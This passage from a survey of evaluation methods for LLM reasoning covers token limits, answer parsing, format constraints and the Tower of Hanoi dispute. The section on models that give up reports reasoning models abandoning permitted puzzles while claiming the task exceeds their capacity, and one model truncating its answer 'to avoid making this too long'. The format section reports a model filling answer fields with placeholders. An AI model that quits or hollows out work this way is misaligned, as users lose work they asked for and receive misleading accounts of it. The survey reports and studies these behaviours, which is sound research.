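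*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) instead excludes trials that hit the token limit and calculates accuracy from the rest. This avoids penalising a model for the limit, but it can leave very few trials. In one test of whether models notice a contradiction, each condition had 20 trials, but for Phi-4-reasoning-plus only seven counted in one condition and none in another.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable responses for a less convincing reason. A manual check of 500 responses found that the answer parser had failed on 1.3% of them. The model had usually contradicted itself, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper argues that the model was at fault, not the parser, and that this supports excluding the responses. But if the model was at fault, excluding them raises its score. The effect is negligible when 1.3%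 of responses are excluded but would be large at 40%.

Another approach is to prevent truncation when generating problems. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues exclude problems whose shortest solution would not fit in the model's output window. They also estimate the tokens needed for the prompt and the solution, add a reserve of 15% of the budget, and shrink the problem until the total is at most 85% of the budget.

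These rules guarantee that an answer can fit within the token budget, but the reasoning may still be too long. They leave at least 30% of the budget for reasoning, or 9,600 of 32,000 tokens. If the solution used the other 70%, about 93% of responses would run out of tokens, given a median reasoning length of 20,000 tokens and the spread assumed above. Shrinking problems to fit each model's budget also means that models with different limits may face different problems, which makes their average scores harder to compare.

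After the run, Srivastava and colleagues label a response as an overflow if it exceeds the token budget and give a warning if it uses more than 85% of the budget. If the service enforces the limit, a truncated response uses exactly the full budget, so it would only receive the warning. The stop reason is a more reliable sign of truncation.

### Reading the answer

An answer reader usually consists of text patterns, and small differences between patterns can greatly change the score. Verma generated one set of GSM8K responses with Qwen3-8B and scored it with three readers.

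| Rule for finding the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 90.4% |
| Take the number after a marker made of four hash signs | 87.9% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, then fall back on the last number | 54.6% |

The strict rule missed some correct answers that were not next to the marker. The loosest rule did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate calculations, so loosening a rule does not always increase the number of answers marked correct.

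Many researchers extract answers by applying several rules in a fixed order. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries the hash marker first, then a boxed answer, then the words "the answer is", and finally the last number. Fewer than 0.1% of responses remained unreadable. But on a chain task, the last number in an unfinished response is often an intermediate value. That value will match the correct answer by chance about 5% of the time if there are 19 possible answers, and about half the time if the answer is "even" or "odd". Laber and colleagues avoid these chance matches by reading only the text after the reasoning section and accepting only boxed answers.

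Programs that extract answers from responses can also fail because of notation or formatting. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a public extraction program for a multilingual set of word problems. The program treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read a German answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, as 1. In *ABCD* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions, the extraction rules found an answer in only about 70% to 80% of responses from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. When the rules found no answer, the researchers chose one at random.

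Failure rates vary by task as well as by model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-based reader failed on 5.2% of a three-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's responses to easy science questions, 32.4% of its responses to graduate-level ones and 47.4% of its responses to MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many subjects. These tests differ in more than difficulty, but a reader that passes a check on easy problems may still fail on hard ones, so the manual check should include responses from every level.

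### The effect of strict formats on accuracy

A required format can also change the answer itself. Researchers distinguish between asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the format.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, including JSON and XML. To keep parse failures out of the comparison, it applied looser rules to malformed responses and used a language model to judge the mathematics answers. The averages for the open models, whose trained parameters are public, were as follows.

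| | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | not required | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting the format, not from enforcing it. Enforcement made many more responses valid but did not increase the number of correct answers. With a strict parser, the score in the middle row would have been much lower, because 44% of those responses were not in a valid format.

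Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no loss when the prompt only requested a format. Enforcing XML, however, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's score on mathematics problems by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem with algebra. These responses were valid XML, so counting parse failures would not have revealed the missing answers.

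The complexity of the format also seems to matter. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could answer in free form. It solved 51% when it had to produce valid JSON with no specified fields, a drop that was not statistically significant, and 34% when it had to follow a detailed JSON specification of 1,774 characters.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, dispute that enforcement does harm. They hold the reasoning and the prompt fixed, and prove that blocking invalid tokens in the answer cannot then make a correct answer less likely:

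P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, free) / Z

Z is the product of the total probabilities that the model gave to permitted tokens at each position along the correct answer, so it is at most 1. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 60% to the correct token, 25% to other permitted tokens and 15% to tokens that break the format. Then Z is 0.85, and enforcing the format raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 0.60/0.85, or about 71%.

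The proof applies only if the format permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues also tested enforcing the format on a task where models join the last letters of several names, with the reasoning already written. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

The proof is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results, because in their single-pass tests the model also had to put its reasoning in the required format. Nguyen and colleagues accept that restricting the reasoning can help or hurt, but they report that with the same prompts, enforcement matched or beat free generation even when the reasoning was inside JSON. Lee and colleagues instead measured a small extra loss. Both groups attribute most of the damage to the prompt.

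Letting the model reason freely before it formats the answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. With extended reasoning before a formatted answer, accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11.

A loss of accuracy that is the same at every level is less of a problem for a difficulty curve than one that grows with difficulty. The problems in these experiments mostly require one short answer, so the results are weak evidence about how a strict format affects a 300-item answer.

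### Format errors in longer outputs

Format errors can accumulate just as errors in the steps do. If each item has a 0.1% chance of a slip that makes the whole answer unreadable, such as a missing quotation mark, 99% of answers with ten items will be readable, but only 74% of those with 300. These slips would look the same as mistakes in the values on the difficulty curve.

Parse failures on short outputs are now rare for most models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, where answers have only a few fields, 19 of 21 models produced invalid JSON for less than 2% of text sources. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the two exceptions, did so for 13.2%. Wrong values were a much larger problem. Even models that nearly always followed the format got 17% to 31% of the fields wrong.

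Longer outputs fail more often. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which used a language model to collect experimental results from papers on a metal-coating process, found that unreadable outputs were most common among the longest responses. Some had misplaced braces, and others had exceeded the output limit. In *templar*, a strict parser rejected 28.1% of 409 structured outputs, mostly because they were truncated. The error messages often didn't show the cause. For example, when a model abandoned an attempt mid-string and started again, the program reported an invalid control character.

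Some apparent format errors occur because the model gets stuck repeating itself endlessly. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested small models on clinical notes and found that this was the usual cause when the parser could not find any structured answer in a response.

The choice of answer format can limit how many values are lost to a formatting error. A missing bracket can make a whole JSON list unreadable, but if every value is on its own numbered line, an error usually affects only one value. The numbers also make missing values easy to find. They use extra tokens, so the designer should include them in the token budget.

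### Control conditions

Five control conditions are useful when accuracy drops at high k or m. Each changes one possible cause of the drop and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

| Control | If accuracy recovers | If it stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stored responses again with looser rules | The first reader rejected correct answers | The answers are missing or wrong |
| Double the token budget | Truncation caused the drop | The steps or the answer are at fault, or the responses never end |
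| Supply the correct answer and ask for a copy | The model can write an answer of that length and format | Writing the answer is a problem in itself |
| Ask for the answer in parts | One long response was too much | The model makes mistakes even in short responses |
| Ask for a compact answer, such as a checksum | The model can work out the values but not deliver the list | It makes mistakes in the steps or in the checksum |

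Running a second parser over the existing responses is the easiest check, since it needs no new ones. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined 681 responses that had failed because the model wrapped its JSON in code-block marks. With the marks removed, 48% were valid and the rest had further errors, mostly in length. The valid share was 90% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the formatting error hid further errors much more often in Haiku's responses.

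Looser rules for reading answers can also give credit by accident. To check for this, the designer can score each response against the correct answer to a different problem. The score should be close to chance. If it is much higher, the rules are probably matching numbers that the model never gave as its answer.

The budget sweep should use the same problems at each budget, starting with the hardest level, where truncation is most likely. When Verma raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 problems, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full set changed only seven of 1,319 answers and corrected none. Average length rose only from 290 to 293 tokens, so the larger limit required almost no extra computation. The smallest budget that gives almost no truncation at the hardest level can then be used at every level.

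The copying control separates writing an answer from working it out. If a model copies 300-item answers correctly 90% of the time but solves only 45% of the problems, writing errors cannot explain most of the failures. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used copying as a control for counting. Models copied sequences perfectly at lengths where they could no longer count the items, but copying also collapsed at greater lengths. One model's copying collapsed at five times its counting limit and another's at only 1.2 times, so the second model's failures slightly above its counting limit could come from either counting or copying.

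A copying test should use the problem's real answer, because the amount of repetition in a text affects how hard it is to copy. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* suggests that models find their place by matching the preceding symbols instead of tracking the position, so a repeated passage can send them to the wrong place. Copying needs little reasoning and leaves most of the token budget for the answer, so a model that passes the test may still have its output truncated on the original problem.

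Asking for the answer in parts shortens each response. In the running example, the designer can make three requests with the same lists, for values 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300. The model must still work through the whole chain to answer the last request. Alternatively, each request can start from the last value of the previous part, which also shortens the reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used the second method for the Tower of Hanoi.

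The fair comparison for full-answer accuracy is the probability that all the parts are correct. If an answer has three parts, each correct 80% of the time, and errors are independent, all three are correct only 51% of the time. A full-answer accuracy of 50% would then be no evidence that length reduced accuracy further.

A checksum is a single number calculated from the whole list. One version multiplies each value by its position, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 97. For the list 8, 3, 6, 1, 4, 9, 2, 7, the total is 180 and the remainder is 83. Swapping the 3 and the 6 changes the remainder to 80 but would not change a plain sum. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

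The checksum adds a multiplication and an addition for every value, so a wrong result could come from the extra arithmetic. Asking the model for the checksum of a list given in the prompt shows how often that happens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) proposes another compact answer for the Tower of Hanoi, a program that prints the list of moves. Such a program tests whether the model knows the procedure, but not whether it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

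## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about a difficulty curve involves token limits, shortened answers and accumulating errors. It began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed almost completely once a puzzle passed a certain size. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning, while critics blamed the design of the experiment. The group revised its paper in November 2025, and other researchers have since tested the competing explanations.

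### What the Apple study found

Shojaee and colleagues varied the size of four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks. They collected 25 responses from each model at each size, with a token budget of 64,000. Most of the analysis compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

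They analysed only responses in the requested format. One of their scores, 18.2%, is impossible with 25 responses but matches 4 out of 22, so the filter probably removed some responses. These may include shortened answers that should have counted as failures.

There were four main findings:

- Accuracy collapsed. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and soon reached zero. Without extended reasoning, models did as well or better on small puzzles but collapsed sooner.
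- Thinking got shorter. The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size, then fell near the collapse, although most responses were well below the token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini.
- Supplying an algorithm did not help. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size with and without it, on both the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping.
- The number of moves did not predict which puzzle was harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11.

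Only one of the two supplied algorithms required search. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm was the standard recursive procedure, which a model can follow without searching, although it has to keep track of many unfinished sub-tasks. The checker-jumping pseudocode tries each possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, a search that can take many more steps than the solution it finds. The checker-jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models fail to carry out steps they already know.

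### The token-limit argument

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The reply proposed asking for a program instead of a list of moves. An early version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a budget of 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse.

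Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles but go straight to the final list. The corrected version assumes a single list at 10 tokens per move. The last column below assumes the model also drafts the full list once in its reasoning.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
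| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

The 64,000-token budget fits a single list for at most 12 disks. At eight disks, the list takes up only 4% of the budget, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. The second column of token counts matters because Shojaee and colleagues' prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that followed this instruction would have had room for at most 11 disks.

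Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early rather than reach a hard limit. The evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This shows that shortened answers occur, but not how often.

Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, because writing out every move would take about 330,000 tokens. Accuracy was very high and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few for reliable statistics. The recursive program is a standard programming exercise, so the models could have reproduced it from memory.

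A smaller complaint is that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than just any valid one. The grader accepted any valid solution, and the revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest.

### Unsolvable river crossings

In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for k people, the puzzle has a solution if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. A boat for three can therefore get at most five pairs across.

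The original study gave six or more pairs a boat that held only three people, and scored every response to these problems as a failure. Lawsen was right that the problems have no solution, but went too far in claiming that models lost marks for recognising this, since the comment doesn't report how many responses did so.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes from the revised paper. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a problem that can be solved in 11 trips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move on that problem at about the fourth trip.

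Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each setting. The model reliably solved problems with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which need a long answer but very little planning. One pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, so 100 pairs need 99 trips out and 98 back. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where the solution is much shorter but few sequences of trips work.

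The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty parameter for this puzzle, even without the unsolvable cases. Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of 2025 collapsed as early as three pairs.

### First errors and temperature zero

The revised paper also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues reject the token-limit explanation for failures on the smaller puzzles. Their main evidence is that the first error typically came too early for the model to have run out of tokens, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight.

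A small, steady error rate would also produce early errors. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, its first error comes at move 100 on average, whether the solution has 1,000 moves or 4,000. The finding is therefore consistent with either a failure of reasoning or a steady error rate.

However, a constant rate of 1% does not fit all the results, because it would give an accuracy of 73% at five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula allows near-perfect accuracy on short puzzles followed by a steep fall.

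Shojaee and colleagues consider it inconsistent that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Single responses can vary this much by chance. At an error rate of 1% per move, 39% of responses would fail before move 50 and 37% would get past move 100. The recorded failure can also come later than the first mistake, because the simulator only checks whether each move is legal and doesn't detect legal moves in the wrong direction.

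The second part of the reply concerns random token choice. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, and it collapsed at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random choices were therefore not the main cause of the collapse.

This leaves room for systematic mistakes, which a model repeats whenever the same situation recurs. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, errors arise in the model's internal calculations before it chooses a token, so temperature doesn't affect them. Temperature zero may also cause failures. On Blocks World with four blocks, it reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 44.1% to near zero.

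### Shorter requests

If the length of the answer caused the collapse, splitting the puzzle into short requests should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3 to 10 disks, again with ten attempts at each size. In each request, they asked for a fixed number of moves from the current position. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

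Tokens per request also fell on the largest puzzles. The number of moves requested stayed the same, so the length of the required answer cannot explain the fall.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic weakness on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. But execution errors could produce the same result, because splitting the answer does not reduce the total number of moves.

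Their second experiment is harder to explain by slips alone. Two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, and they began to struggle at only four disks, which take 15 moves. Most of these dialogues contained no illegal moves. The models moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found similar loops. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one move at a time through a software tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet their performance collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. When they returned to a position in the eight-disk puzzle, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

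In the full-solution runs by Su and colleagues, no response reached the budget of 30,000 tokens, which is further evidence against a token limit as the cause of the collapse. But they ran each test only once, so the exact size at which each model collapsed is uncertain. The models could also see all their earlier moves, so some of the looping may be the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes.

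Both groups asked models to continue from the middle of the puzzle without telling them how. Starting there shortens each answer but may make planning harder, since the textbook solution starts with all the disks on one peg.

### Supplying a rule for every move

Raju and Netrapalli removed the need for planning instead. Their ten-disk test, described earlier, shuffles the disk labels and supplies a rule for every move. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, and their threshold formula fitted the results. They report that the simpler formula, which assumes independent errors, does not fit their data well.

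From their fitted parameters, we can calculate accuracy at the lengths of complete solutions for five to eight disks.

| Model | 31 moves | 63 moves | 127 moves | 255 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 52% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 59% | 12% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68% | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |

If its results were plotted against the number of disks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would seem to collapse between six and eight disks, close to where Shojaee and colleagues saw other models collapse. But the puzzle size and the method stayed the same in this test, so the number of moves must have caused the collapse. This is the best evidence that a model can collapse without failing to plan.

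However, the error rates from one study can't be applied to the other. The formula gives DeepSeek R1 an accuracy of 0.2% at 255 moves, but the model solved 18.2% of ordinary eight-disk puzzles in the Apple study. The shuffled labels and the binary rule probably make each move harder, and familiarity with the ordinary solution may also have helped the model in the Apple study. Raju and Netrapalli also did not sort failures by type, so some failures could be shortened lists.

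Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, combined a supplied rule with short requests. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, usually with 25 or 50 runs per setting, and compared three methods:

- The model writes the whole solution in one response.
- The model writes as many moves as it can, then restarts from the position it has reached.
- The model makes a single move per request and sees only the rules, the strategy and the current position.

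One move per request generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate for any individual move was at most 8%. Most of its mistakes were in choosing a move rather than updating the position.

Voting can remove errors this rare. Suppose a model chooses the same wrong move 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the system keeps sampling until one move leads by three votes. The wrong move then wins about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle rises from 0.003% to 99.9%. Pushkin and Abbé describe a system of this kind by Meyerson and colleagues, who used it to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of about a million steps without a mistake.

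Voting fails when a model usually gets a particular step wrong. In checker jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got some updates wrong more than half the time. They tended to add or drop a checker when copying a long row of the same colour.

Where these hard steps occur depends on the size of the puzzle, so a larger puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of attempts at 13 checkers per side, 100% at 14, 0% at 15 and 96% at 16. A designer who tested only 13 and 15 would conclude that the model had reached its limit.

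Taken together, the Tower of Hanoi experiments form a rough two-by-two comparison.

| | Whole list in one response | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| No rule supplied | Collapse at about seven to nine disks | Collapse at about eight disks or fewer |
| Rule supplied | Collapse at a similar length | Low error rate per move up to 12 disks |

Neither shortening the response nor including a rule in the prompt was enough alone, but the two together worked. This is possibly because long responses lead to execution errors, while requests that start in the middle of the puzzle create a planning problem unless the prompt includes a rule. The comparison is only suggestive because the four conditions used different models and prompts. Testing all four on the same model in a single study would settle much of the question.

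### Models that give up

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models abandon the puzzle. They gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models read the reasoning. They counted a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the task and claimed that it was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. They call this context anxiety.

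| Model | Share of failures due to giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The two models at the top are the ones Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely, and both gave up nearly every time on the largest puzzles. This supports Lawsen's corrected argument for these two models but not for the others. The shares also combine all puzzle sizes, and models gave up more often as puzzles grew, so giving up may explain fewer of the failures at seven or eight disks.

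A model that gives up might have failed anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no statements of concern about length. On seven-disk problems, which were left out of the training, the rate of such statements fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of problems solved rose only from one to two out of 30. Most of the attempts that no longer ended in giving up must therefore have failed in some other way. On five-disk problems, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

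They also argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that had expressed worry about how many tokens they needed overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. Because the models were asked for these estimates after they had responded, the overestimate could be a result of the worry rather than its cause.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and newer models have since replaced it. The puzzle sizes at which the tested models failed are therefore not evidence of the limits of current models.

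### Which explanation fits which finding

The table compares each explanation with the findings. "Possible" means that the explanation is consistent with a finding but has little direct support.

| Finding | Token limit | Shortened answer | Execution error | Failure to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at 13 or more disks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Collapse at seven to nine disks | No | Partly | Yes | Possible |
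| Shorter thinking near the collapse | No | Yes | No | Possible |
| No gain from the Tower of Hanoi algorithm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illegal moves early in the list | No | No | Yes | Possible |
| Collapse at temperature zero | No | Possible | Yes, if systematic | Possible |
| Collapse with short requests and no rule | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Failure on river crossings with three pairs | No | No | No | Yes |

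The token limit explains failures on only the largest puzzles, most of which the revised paper leaves out. A 64,000-token limit could still have prevented a correct answer with 12 disks, but not with eight.

Shortened answers are the best explanation for the fall in thinking tokens, and probably for most of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on large puzzles. They cannot explain illegal moves near the start of a move list, or loops when the model has to make only one move at a time. They also explain almost none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures.

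Execution error explains more of the Tower of Hanoi results, including the decline when the prompt supplies a rule, than any other explanation does. But it doesn't explain why the models' reasoning gets shorter, since more moves should require more working. It also doesn't explain the failures on short river crossings well, since a model that made a mistake on 1% of trips would still complete an 11-trip solution about 90% of the time.

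A failure to plan is consistent with those river crossings and with the loops, where models made legal moves that brought them no closer to a solution. It cannot explain the decline that Raju and Netrapalli measured, because their rule determines every move. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore poor evidence of a general limit on reasoning. The failures on short river crossings are better evidence of a planning weakness in the models Apple tested.
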